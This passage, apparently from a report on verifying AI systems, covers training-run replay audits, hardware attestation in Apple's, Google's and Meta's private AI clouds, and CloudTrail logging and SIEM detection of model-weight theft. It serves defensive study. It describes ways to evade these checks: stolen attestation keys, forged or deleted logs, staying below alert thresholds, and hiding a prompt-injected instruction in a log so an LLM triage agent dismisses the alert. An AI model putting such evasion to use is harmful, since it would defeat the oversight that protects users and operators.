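The most ambitious test is Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fixes the order of every addition and makes processors from different manufacturers round in the same way. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore replay a training step and get exactly the same bits. They can then check the step by comparing hashes, without allowing a margin of error that a forger could exploit. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a hash for every step.

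This made training about five times slower than with standard software. It also left the auditors with roughly 85,000 steps to replay, too many for one machine, so Gensyn wants volunteers to share the work. Donaghy and colleagues write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that the training was as declared. The hash proves this only once auditors have replayed every step, and even then the replay would not flag a harmful document in the published dataset. Also, few commercial developers would publish all their data.

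Auditors who check only a sample are much more likely to catch large frauds than small ones. Using the same arithmetic as for the chip inspections, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 random checks are needed for a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fake. In their experiments, which used models with at most 500,000 parameters, 10 checks missed between 31% and 49% of such runs. They also tried to identify the fakes from training statistics, without recomputing anything, and did little better than chance.

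In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note that an auditor who checks 10 steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of picking a single bad step. They also tested a complete audit on 100 fine-tuning steps of a model with 7 billion parameters. They planted two false reports and a skipped update, had the provider seal its records, and drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed. At the eighth, the recorded weight movement was zero, but recomputation gave about 0.085. The seal was intact because the number was already false when the provider sealed it.

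That audit stopped at the first failure and never reached the skipped update, which a separate targeted check caught. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. In other tests on models of this size, the record-keeping slowed training by 13% to 50%. Almost all of the slowdown came from making the arithmetic repeatable, and the hashing added less than 1%. The auditor needed the same type of processor and software as the provider.

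*Training Witnesses* (2026) combines attestation with recomputation of random steps. The verifier first checks that an approved program produced the transcript and that the final weights match an entry in it, then recomputes a sample of the updates.

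## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proving which software is running

A company can keep a perfect log of the software it has approved and still run something else on its servers. Outsiders can't inspect those servers, and they can't trust the software to identify itself accurately. Attestation addresses this problem by having the server's hardware sign a statement of which software is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), launched in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, uses attestation on every request.

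Apple's technical introduction, *Private Cloud Compute*, gives two examples of problems that customers of an ordinary cloud service have no way to detect. A new version of the software may start logging sensitive data that the old version did not log, or a machine that decrypts incoming traffic may record thousands of requests while engineers fix a fault.

Encryption alone can't solve the problem, because a language model needs readable text. A messaging company, by contrast, can deliver messages without being able to read them. Techniques for computing on encrypted data can handle simple jobs such as producing a digital signature. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Google's rival service by the security firm NCC Group, estimates that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than such jobs.

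### Measured boot and attestation

Measured boot is a way of starting a computer so that its hardware ends up with a trustworthy hash of everything it loaded. Designs differ, but in outline it works like this:

1. When the server powers on, the chip runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon.
2. This program hashes the next piece of software before starting it, and the chip stores the hash in a protected register.
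3. That software hashes the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system and the applications.
4. The chip signs the final value with a private key that never leaves it. The signed statement also includes a public key belonging to the server.
5. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the value with a list of approved ones.

In a common version of steps 2 and 3, the register works like a hash chain:

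$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of software and $m_i$ is the measurement so far. Software can add to the measurement, but nothing short of a restart can set it back. A malicious operating system therefore can't hide, because the previous program hashed it before it gained control. Nitro protects early log entries on the same principle.

The public key in step 4 protects against a rogue server that fetches a genuine server's statement and presents it as its own. If the verifier encrypts its data to the key in the statement, the rogue server can't read the data.

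Measured boot only records what a machine loads. Secure boot blocks software that the manufacturer hasn't signed from loading. Apple uses both, and also stops its servers from loading new code after they have started. This restriction matters because an attacker who exploits a bug in a running program may not change the measurement.

### One request, from phone to server

Before PCC can answer requests, Apple publishes the measurements of each software release in an append-only log and prepares the servers. The accounting firm EY (2026) audited this process, and its report includes Apple's description of it. A toolkit collects each server's measurements and compares them with the approved values in the log. A server must pass five checks before Apple's offline certificate authority issues it a certificate.

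Suppose an iPhone user then asks for a summary of a long medical letter, which requires a larger model than the phone can run.

1. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's network address. It includes a single-use credential showing that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
2. A load balancer, the machine that spreads work across the data centre, returns a small set of servers that are probably free.
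3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and whether the measurement matches a release in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can open it.
5. One of them decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the letter.

Each server also picks new random keys for its disk at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

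The PCC log gives stronger protection than the logs for website certificates. A fraudulent certificate can work until somebody finds it, but a PCC server running unlogged software gets no readable data. An Apple engineer who wanted to record users' prompts would first have to put the altered software in the public log, and Apple couldn't later remove the entry without detection.

However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software, or less if an update replaces that release. Until then, phones accept servers running the release, but outsiders have only its hash and can't inspect the software. A bad release could therefore handle requests for weeks before any outside researcher had a chance to find the problem.

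### Who checks what

| Question | Who can check |
|---|---|
| Has Apple certified this server? | the phone, before it sends data |
| Is the server's measurement in the log? | the phone, before it sends data |
| Has the log only grown? | anyone with Apple's research tools |
| Does the published software match its measurement? | researchers, once Apple releases the software |
| Does the software protect privacy as promised? | researchers, though Apple publishes source code for only some of it |
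| Did Apple follow its own procedure when preparing servers? | EY |
| Does the chip have a hidden back door? | nobody outside Apple, in practice |
| Is the model's answer any good? | none of the above |

EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026, but stated that it gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI services, which can give bad advice even when they run on an attested server.

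Apple designs the chips, runs the log and writes the phone software that checks it. Someone who distrusts Apple as a whole therefore has to examine the phone as well as the server. Researchers would also have to rule out a split view, in which the log presents different contents to different parties.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can download, run and modify a release. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher called Drinor used this environment to find a bug in the program that sets up a server as it starts. An attacker who controlled the server's setup instructions could use the bug to write files with full administrative rights and redirect the server's operational data to an outside machine. One of the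 checks that might have stopped this was an empty function in Apple's published source code.

Apple paid $150,000. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, dates from May 2026 and gives a milder description: an attacker with a privileged network position might be able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the bug in release 5E290.3. Publishing the software helped in finding the bug, but attestation did not, because the faulty program was part of the software that Apple had approved and logged.

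Drinor worked on a virtual machine, which required Apple to adapt the boot process and the core of the operating system. The virtual machine is good for finding software bugs but can't be used to test the physical chip, on which everything else depends.

### The chip maker, its keys and physical access

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. Anderson and colleagues point out that whoever designs the hardware can always build in a hidden way to copy data out, whether or not they want that power. The manufacturer may also hold secret keys that would let it vouch for a false measurement. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who worries that a manufacturer could share these keys willingly or under legal pressure.

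The other assumption is that attackers can't physically access the machine. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which all place a cheap device between an ordinary server processor and its memory. Together they affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, hardware features that isolate a program and encrypt its memory. Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines, and TEE.fail showed that this also undermined the protection of AI workloads on NVIDIA's graphics processors.

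Someone with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one, with a genuine signature. Intel and AMD replied that the features are not meant to stop such physical attacks, and NVIDIA said physical security can reduce the risk. These are fair descriptions of the products, but a remote user who relies on attestation also relies on physical security such as locks, cameras and guards.

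The attacks weren't aimed at Apple's own chips, but Apple's threat model includes a similar attack, in which someone has physical possession of a server and can extract the data it is processing. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. EY's audit didn't cover physical security at the three companies that host some of the servers, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year.

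Apple also tries to limit what an attacker gains from compromising one server. The load balancer can't identify the user, so an attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to that server. As a hypothetical example, suppose PCC has 10,000 servers and a phone encrypts each request for ten of them. If the load balancer spreads requests evenly, one compromised server could decrypt 0.1% of them. A user who sends 1,000 requests would still have a 63% chance that at least one is encrypted for the compromised server. The attacker can't choose when this happens, and sees no name unless the request text contains one. This makes it hard to target a particular politician or journalist, but it protects users much less against having some of their data exposed eventually.

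### PCC moves into Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some PCC requests on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. PCC now depends partly on two of the product lines that the 2025 attacks affected.

Apple writes that it doesn't rely on those features alone. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. These measures would make a stolen key much less useful. A key from a second-hand Intel server shouldn't work, because the server isn't in the ledger. Someone who tampers with a machine already in the fleet gets past the ledger but still has to defeat the second vendor's hardware.

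*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side of the arrangement, which includes open-source host-machine software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple keeps control of the PCC software, and its devices accept only releases it has approved.

In June, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period, with an updated security guide later in the year. It also promised researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, which would let them test some of what they can't test in a virtual machine. EY's audit period ended before the announcement, so the audit is evidence only about the older servers.

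### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on sensitive data from users' phones. The servers use AMD's SEV-SNP and Google's AI chips, TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that the company publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any requests.

At launch, however, the phone didn't compare the server's measurement with that ledger. According to Anderson and colleagues, the phone encrypted its request to a public key that Google had built into its software. An internal system called Borg Prime checked the server's attestation and issued a token if the attestation passed. Another internal system then used the matching private key on the server's behalf. The phone therefore relied on Google to do the check properly.

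NCC Group spent 100 person-days on its reviews. It found that the timing of requests might reveal who sent them under certain conditions, though it rated this as hard to exploit. It also found ways to overload parts of the system and a weakness in the protocol that connects phones to servers. Its main conclusion was that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but can't protect them from Google as a whole, which could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies data out. NCC Group considered this unavoidable. That is surely true in part, since Google makes the TPUs, but Apple's phones check measurements themselves, which is a better solution to at least the software part of the problem. The reviews also excluded the AMD platform, which includes the part of the system that the physical attacks target.

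Google has since moved towards Apple's approach. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published an updated technical description, a public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before sending data.

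The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), introduced a plan for persistent memory. Until now the service has kept no data after a task ends. Google intends to store users' context in encrypted databases, with the keys held only on the users' devices, and to decrypt it briefly inside a protected server when the model needs it. A compromised server could then expose months of a user's history instead of a single request, so it will be more important that the phone's check works.

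### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to let WhatsApp users summarise messages and get writing suggestions without Meta reading their chats. It runs on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, so the 2025 attacks are also relevant to it. According to Meta, the phone checks the server's measurement against a ledger kept by a third party. Meta would need the third party's cooperation to rewrite the ledger, so in this respect the design goes further than Apple's or Google's.

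### Are the weights covered?

A server can run the approved program with a different model. Apple protects model files against alteration in the same way as code, but its promise to publish measurements refers to code. Its research environment comes with demonstration models, so outsiders may not be able to study the model that answers users. Google describes its ledger entries as hashes of application programs. If the weights are in separate files, Google could replace the model without adding an entry. Including a hash of the weights in each attestation would link an answer to a signed model release.

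The same hardware can keep a model's weights secret. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum essay, explains that a company can encrypt its weights so that only an attested server can decrypt them. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it without also breaking the protections around users' requests. AI companies may find this a better reason to adopt the technology than their customers' privacy.

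### Privacy against logging

The bank whose chatbot gave bad mortgage advice would want a record of every request, including who sent it and what the model answered. Apple designed PCC to prevent such a record. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and engineers cannot log in remotely. Apple decides in advance which log fields and metrics may leave a server, and a filtering program blocks the rest.

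They had good reason, because logs are one of the easiest ways for private data to leak. Drinor's attack redirected the data that PCC servers report about their own operation. NCC Group found a similar risk at Google. Google had disabled memory dumps for the programs that handle raw user data, but its crash-investigation tool still showed developers those programs' error messages, which might contain whatever a program was processing when it failed. Google replied that it strips log messages of any text that isn't fixed in the program's code, but conceded that a bug could defeat this. NCC Group recommended that outside auditors examine the logging rules.

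Keeping so little user data makes incidents harder to investigate. If an attacker had exploited Drinor's bug before Apple fixed it, Apple probably couldn't have notified the users whose data had leaked, because the servers don't identify users or keep their requests. A SIEM also can't search for suspicious prompts if they weren't recorded. Some controls still work in a reduced form. For example, Google limits how many requests a device can make by having a separate server issue anonymous tokens, so the server that counts the requests never receives their contents.

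The conflict is less severe when logging staff and software than when logging users. A company can log every software release, configuration change and administrative command in full detail without recording a single prompt, and those are the entries most likely to reveal an insider. It can leave the record of each request with the customer, who already has both the question and the answer. Google's Pixel phones list each use of Private AI Compute in a network log that the owner can open. A bank could similarly store its chatbot's conversations on its own systems, under its own rules, while the cloud provider keeps nothing.

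## Amazon CloudTrail: watching who reads stored model weights

If an AI company keeps its model weights in S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS CloudTrail can record each request to that storage, including who made it and from where. CloudTrail delivers the records as log files to a bucket (a storage container) that the company chooses, and a security information and event management (SIEM) system can search them for signs of theft.

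### A signed digest every hour

CloudTrail computes a SHA-256 hash of every log file it delivers. Once an hour it also writes a digest file listing the last hour's log files and their hashes. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that each digest includes the signature of the previous one, so the digests form a hash chain with one link per hour instead of one per event.

Amazon signs each digest with a private key. The signature covers the digest's end time, its storage location, its hash and the previous digest's signature. Because the location is included, nobody can pass off one hour's digest as another's.

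AWS provides a command called `validate-logs`, which works backwards through the chain:

1. It fetches the newest digest in the chosen period and checks that the file is where its own contents place it.
2. It gets Amazon's public key for that period and checks the signature.
3. It hashes each log file on the digest's list and compares the results.
4. It moves to the previous digest and repeats these checks until it reaches the start of the period or the chain ends.

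The command reports a hash mismatch if someone has edited a log file and "not found" if someone has deleted one. It identifies the file but not the altered entry, and one file can hold several minutes of activity.

The command checks only files that appear in a digest, so it reports no error if an intruder adds a fake log file to the bucket. To expose the fake, somebody has to run the command in its detailed mode and notice that the file is missing from the output.

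Turning on the feature only makes CloudTrail produce digests. The company has to run the validation itself, and nothing ensures that it does.

### When a digest is missing

CloudTrail delivers a digest with an empty list of log files even for an hour with no activity, so inactivity cannot explain a missing digest. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives several innocent causes, including incorrect bucket permissions and a CloudTrail outage. In both cases, CloudTrail tries to deliver the digest later, and the chain may look broken in the meantime. The company can check for recorded delivery errors before it suspects that someone deleted the file.

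Until the digest turns up, the company can't validate that hour's log files, even if they are all in the bucket.

An administrator can also turn validation off. If it is off from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January, CloudTrail never creates digests for those eight days, and the chain restarts with a digest that has no predecessor. If someone stops logging altogether, CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover everything up to and including the stop command, so the account that gave it should be on record.

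The hourly schedule also helps expose truncation, which a plain hash chain can't reveal. If an intruder deletes the last six digests, the rest of the chain is still valid, but the results end six hours early. Somebody has to read the output carefully to notice. In one of AWS's sample outputs, the summary lists 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files as valid, but the second figure appears to leave out the log files listed in the faulty digest, which the command couldn't check.

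### The reads that CloudTrail leaves out

AWS distinguishes management events, such as creating a bucket or changing its permissions, from data events, such as reading or writing a file inside it. Downloading a weights file is a data event, called `GetObject`. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail doesn't log data events unless the customer turns on logging for them.

Integrity validation, by contrast, is on by default for logging configurations that a customer creates in AWS's web console, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. A company that accepts both defaults gets a tamper-evident log that doesn't record reads of its weights, so the log would pass validation and show no sign of the theft even if a thief had copied every file.

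AWS charges extra for data events, but the price is low for this purpose. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* gives the price as $0.10 per 100,000 events, so recording a million reads a day would cost $1 a day, plus storage. Customers can also limit logging to certain buckets or requests, so cost is a poor reason not to log access to the weights, even if it may be a fair reason not to log every file a company owns.

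CloudTrail leaves some gaps even with data events on. It reports the number of bytes sent for only some kinds of request, and its count for uploads is zero. It also records requests to AWS's services, not what happens inside a server. If an engineer copies the weights from the disk of a server that has already loaded them, S3 receives no request, so CloudTrail has no read to record.

### Why the scheme rests on trust in Amazon

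Amazon writes the log entries, holds the private signing keys and supplies the public keys for checking the signatures. An AI company can delete log files or turn off the recording, but it can't rewrite an entry and sign the result without Amazon's private key. This helps a court that wants to know what the company did.

The scheme is much weaker if the suspect is Amazon, one of its employees, or someone who has stolen its keys. Amazon could leave its own staff's reads out of the log or sign a second set of digests. The AI company can protect itself against later rewriting of the log by having an outside party record each new digest, but that wouldn't reveal a read that Amazon never logged.

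*Agent Flight Recorder* concludes that a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for a company's internal audits, where nobody has to convince an outsider. For a company worried mainly about intruders and its own staff, CloudTrail is probably good enough too, as long as few people can delete from the bucket. CloudTrail puts digests in the same bucket as the logs but in a different folder, so the company can set stricter permissions for them.

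### One read on its way to an alert

Suppose that at 02:14 on a Sunday, data engineer 5's account downloads a 200-gigabyte weights file to a computer outside the company's network.

The SIEM can't react to an event until it arrives. AWS says the delay averages about five minutes but doesn't guarantee this. *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) measured the delay in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. In a region with little activity, almost every event took the full five minutes, apparently because CloudTrail collects events for that long before writing a file. Other companies' accounts may behave differently.

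At 10 gigabits per second, the download takes 160 seconds, which is about the average delay, so the alert may arrive after the thief has the file. The alert can still help the company block the account before the thief takes anything else, but stopping the download itself would require a permission check or a limit on transfer speed.

The SIEM next parses the record into its common fields.

| CloudTrail field | Value in this event | Common field |
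|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | Sunday, 02:14:09 UTC | time |
| `userIdentity` | data engineer 5, signed in without a second factor | account |
| `eventName` | `GetObject` | action |
| `sourceIPAddress` | an address outside the company | source address |
| `requestParameters` | production weights file | file |
| `additionalEventData` | 200 gigabytes sent | bytes out |

AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that events don't appear in any specific order within the log files, so the SIEM has to sort them by time. The digests can prove that a file's contents haven't changed, but the order of events still depends on the timestamps in the entries. The SIEM also has to allow for delayed events, because a rule that examines only the last ten minutes of events would miss one that arrived 16 hours late.

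The record becomes more useful when the SIEM combines it with other sources. The staff directory shows that engineer 5 cleans training data and is on leave. Network records show that nobody at the company has used this address before, and the release calendar shows no release scheduled for the weekend. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they are a strong reason to wake someone up.

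A SIEM rule that flags weight downloads by machines outside the training cluster now raises an alert. The analyst on duty suspends the account, phones the engineer, and searches for other files that the same account or address has read.

### Four detections for stored weights

The company might start with these detections. The numbers are only examples.

1. Alert when an account or program reads a weights file and hasn't read one in the past 90 days.
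2. Alert when one account downloads more than 50 gigabytes of weights in 24 hours to machines outside the training cluster.
3. Alert when anyone replaces or deletes a production weights file and there is no approved release for that file, or when the new file's hash doesn't match the signed manifest.
4. Alert when anyone stops the logging, turns off data events or turns off validation, and also when no digest has arrived for two hours.

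Commercial SIEMs include similar rules for new identities. Elastic's SIEM, for example, has a rule that matches the first time a long-term AWS access key is used from a new address. A rule like this will also match every new employee, and it will miss an insider who loads the weights every week.

The volume limit has to exempt the training cluster because its servers load the whole file whenever they restart. A thief could stay below the limit and take the 200-gigabyte file over several days, so the company also needs a limit over a longer period. Since CloudTrail's byte counts are incomplete, the company should compare them with its network records.

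Alerts for unapproved changes should produce the fewest false alarms, because a company rarely replaces its production weights and already requires approval to do so. CloudTrail can record that someone wrote a file, but a separate program has to hash the new contents.

The alert for a missing digest works only because CloudTrail delivers a digest even for hours with no activity. It wouldn't catch someone who turned off only the data events, because the digests would keep arriving on time. CloudTrail logs that change as a management event, which the SIEM should catch. As a backup, a program could read a harmless test file every few minutes, and the SIEM could raise an alert if those reads stopped appearing in the log.

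### A thousand false alerts a day

Suppose accounts and programs make one million reads a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious reads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which sounds very accurate. The daily results are:

- true alerts: $10 \times 0.99 = 9.9$
- false alerts: $999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000$

Roughly a hundred alerts are false for every real one. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 analysts working eight hours a day.

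A better detection rate hardly helps, because catching all ten malicious reads would add only one true alert every ten days. Reducing the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts a day. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with working out this problem for intrusion detection, where it is known as the base-rate fallacy. It also cites measurements from one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks, a far smaller share than in the example.

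*CORTEX* (2025) cites research by AlAhmadi and colleagues for false alarm rates approaching 99%, and industry reports for rates of 40–45%. Part of the difference probably comes from what people count as a false alarm. A rule that flags new readers of the weights works correctly when it matches a new employee, but the analyst still spends ten minutes investigating harmless access.

### Combining signals

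Suppose a second detector, perhaps one based on network records, is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's. If the company investigates only reads that both flag, the numbers change to:

- true alerts: $10 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 9.8$
- false alerts: $999{,}990 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 1$

About 91% of the alerts are now real. The odds that a read is malicious start at about 1 to 100,000, and each detector that flags it multiplies them by $0.99/0.001 = 990$. One flag raises the odds to about 1 to 100, and two raise them to nearly 10 to 1. The second detector doesn't have to be very good to help. If it caught 90% of malicious reads and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, the company would get about nine true alerts and ten false ones.

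False alerts from different detectors are rarely independent. When a new engineer downloads the weights on their first day, the detectors for new readers, new addresses and large transfers all match for the same innocent reason. If a fifth of the first detector's false alerts also set off the second, 200 would remain instead of one. It therefore helps to choose signals with different innocent causes, such as an unfamiliar address and a missing release approval.

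Requiring every signal to match also makes it easier for a thief to escape detection by avoiding just one. A less strict method is to add up scores for each account or machine and have analysts start with the highest totals. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight sets of alerts. One set came from a company's working network, where the researchers simulated an attack, and the others came from test networks.

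They measured how well each score ranked true alerts above false ones. The table below shows the probability that a randomly chosen true alert gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| An alert scores higher if… | Average result |
|---|---|
| its rule has a higher severity rating | 0.72 |
| many alerts concern the same machine or address around that minute | 0.81 |
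| several different rules match for that machine or address around that hour | 0.87 |
| alerts of its type are rare around that day | 0.48 |
| alerts of its type come at irregular times | 0.57 |
| a weighted combination of all five is high | 0.92 |

The best single score was based on the variety of rules that matched on one machine, which fits the arithmetic above. The combined score did better still, even on data that Uetz and colleagues hadn't used to set its weights.

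The 0.92 average overstates how well the scores would work for real-time detection, because they used alerts from both before and after the one being scored. An analyst who has to decide immediately has only the earlier ones. When the scores used only those, the average fell to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity ratings alone. A company could rank alerts as they arrive and update the ranking as more come in.

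Most of the attacks in these tests were also noisy, some setting off hundreds or thousands of alerts, but someone who uses a valid password to steal weights might set off only one.

### Fixed rules and statistical baselines

The four detections above are mostly fixed rules, which run quickly and need little computation. An analyst can see exactly why one matched. But someone has to think of each attack in advance, and staff keep adding exceptions to silence false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for an approved data-cleaning agent can also hide the activity of an attacker who takes over the agent. Elastic recommends keeping alerts for stolen credentials and unusual destinations switched on even when the program responsible is an approved AI agent.

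A statistical baseline compares each event with the same account's past activity, so no one has to choose a limit. If engineer 5 normally reads two gigabytes on a weekday, it might flag a read of 200 gigabytes on a Sunday. It also flags harmless changes, and it may miss a thief who increases the volume slowly, because the thief's earlier reads become part of the baseline.

Uetz and colleagues' results suggest that rarity is a poor signal by itself. The score for rare alerts reached 0.99 on one set, in which 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. On another, with 51 true alerts among 1,819, it was only 0.40, worse than guessing. When an attack repeats the same step many times, its alerts are common and the harmless ones are rare. Unusual reads of weights may be easier to interpret, because few accounts should be reading them, but a company would have to test this on its own logs.

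### Language-model triage

Language models can take over the first round of alert triage. The model searches the SIEM for related events, then either dismisses the alert or passes it to an analyst with a written explanation. Hugging Face's security team used a form of this in 2026.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated attack through a working SIEM and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, investigate each alert using five common methods. The best method missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

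With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found records, but only 30.3% when at least one did. The model treated an empty result as evidence that nothing was wrong, when it may have searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. This could be a serious problem for stored weights, because every search for reads of the weights comes back empty if nobody has turned on data events.

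Asking the model to review its own answer made its results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among several agents. One agent plans the investigation and commits to a verdict. Another challenges the verdict without access to the first agent's reasoning. A judge agent then decides, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in the same setup, so the division of work probably mattered more than the model.

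The benchmark is less useful for deciding whether a company needs a language model at all. Selecting only the alerts from two rules would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts (98%) with no false alarms in the sample. Nobody would have known in advance which two rules to choose, but Uetz and colleagues used alerts from the same simulated attack, and ranking by severity alone scored 0.99 on one set of them.

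*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports far better results for a newer model, GPT-5, which judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one test and 34 of 35 in another. But in these tests the model received the relevant network recording with each alert, whereas Tsegai and colleagues' model had to find the evidence. Half of the 100 alerts were real attacks, so that test is weak evidence of how the model would perform when almost every alert is false. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on both benchmarks.

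Language models also bring a new weakness, because some of the text in a log comes from the attacker. A thief can often choose the name of a file or program, and could hide an instruction to dismiss the alert there. It would be sensible to let the model decide which alerts an analyst reads first, but not to let it close an alert about the weights by itself.

### Uber's detection system

*ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to monitor AI agents on its employees' computers. It searches records of what users asked, how the agents reasoned, and which tools they used. Monitoring these records poses the same problem as monitoring reads of stored weights, because almost all of the activity is harmless. After more than ten months, the system covered over 7,200 computers and processed more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

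In Uber's system, a fast language model dismisses clearly harmless sessions. A slower model then investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods, and company policy. On Uber's own benchmark of 302 tasks, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. Three rival systems caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. Uber's system did worst on attacks that abused permissions, catching one of five. That is a very small sample, but this category is the closest to an insider stealing weights with a valid account.

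The results were worse in daily use. Uber's analysts classified 34% of the alerts as true, 49% as false, and 17% as correct detections of harmless activity, mostly from its own security testers. Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions. Attacks made up 14% of the benchmark but are much rarer in practice, so zero false alarms on 260 tasks was weak evidence that there would be none among 10,000 sessions a day. Still, a queue in which a third of the alerts are real is far better than one in which 1% are.

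Real-time detection was a bigger problem because the program that collects the records runs once an hour. Leaked passwords and keys had often left the company by the time Uber detected them. Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt reaches the agent and uses fixed patterns instead of a language model. It flagged 212 suspected credentials, of which 206 were real. Li and colleagues conclude that simple checks work well for secrets with a recognisable form but fail when detection depends on understanding what a tool does or why an agent used it.

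Cost is another reason to let rules do the first pass. The full system cost about 2.4 cents per benchmark task. At that price, checking a million reads a day would cost $24,000, compared with $1 for logging them, though the real figure would be lower because a read is much simpler than an agent session. At the same price, having the model check only the thousand or so alerts in the earlier example would cost about $24 a day.

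### Alerts that rest on unverified entries

The SIEM usually raises its alert before anyone has verified the log. In the Sunday example, the timing might look like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | the account downloads the weights |
| 02:17 | CloudTrail delivers the log file, and the SIEM raises an alert |
| 02:25 | an analyst suspends the account |
| about 03:00 | CloudTrail delivers the signed digest that covers the log file |
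| whenever somebody runs it | `validate-logs` checks the digest and the log file |

Until the last step, the analyst is relying on an entry that somebody could have altered. An intruder who can write to the bucket might add a fake log file implicating engineer 5, and the SIEM might process it like any other. The intruder might also delete the real file before the SIEM collects it, so that no alert is raised. Validation would later report the file as missing, possibly days after the theft.

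The SIEM also changes the field names in its copy of each event and adds information from other sources, so the copy no longer matches the hash in Amazon's digest. To verify an alert, the analyst must check the original log file. AWS's validation command works only on files in the location where CloudTrail delivered them, so a company that moves its logs into an archive needs to write its own validation tool.

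Waiting an hour for the digest would be a mistake, because a thief can do a lot in that time. The analyst can reasonably suspend an account based on an unverified entry, since a suspension is easy to reverse. Dismissing the engineer or accusing someone in court should wait until the company has validated the original log file. The company can validate logs sooner by running `validate-logs` automatically after each digest arrives, and it can treat a failure as a separate alert.

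## Microsoft's cloud logs: an intrusion caught and records that went missing

Validating CloudTrail's digests can show that nobody has altered the log files, but not that the log is complete. Microsoft's cloud customers have had incomplete logs for three different reasons. In 2023 most victims of an intrusion hadn't paid for the log that revealed it. In 2024 entries disappeared on their way to storage, and in 2025 a researcher found that Microsoft's AI assistant sometimes read files without logging the access properly.

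### The "Big Yellow Taxi" alert

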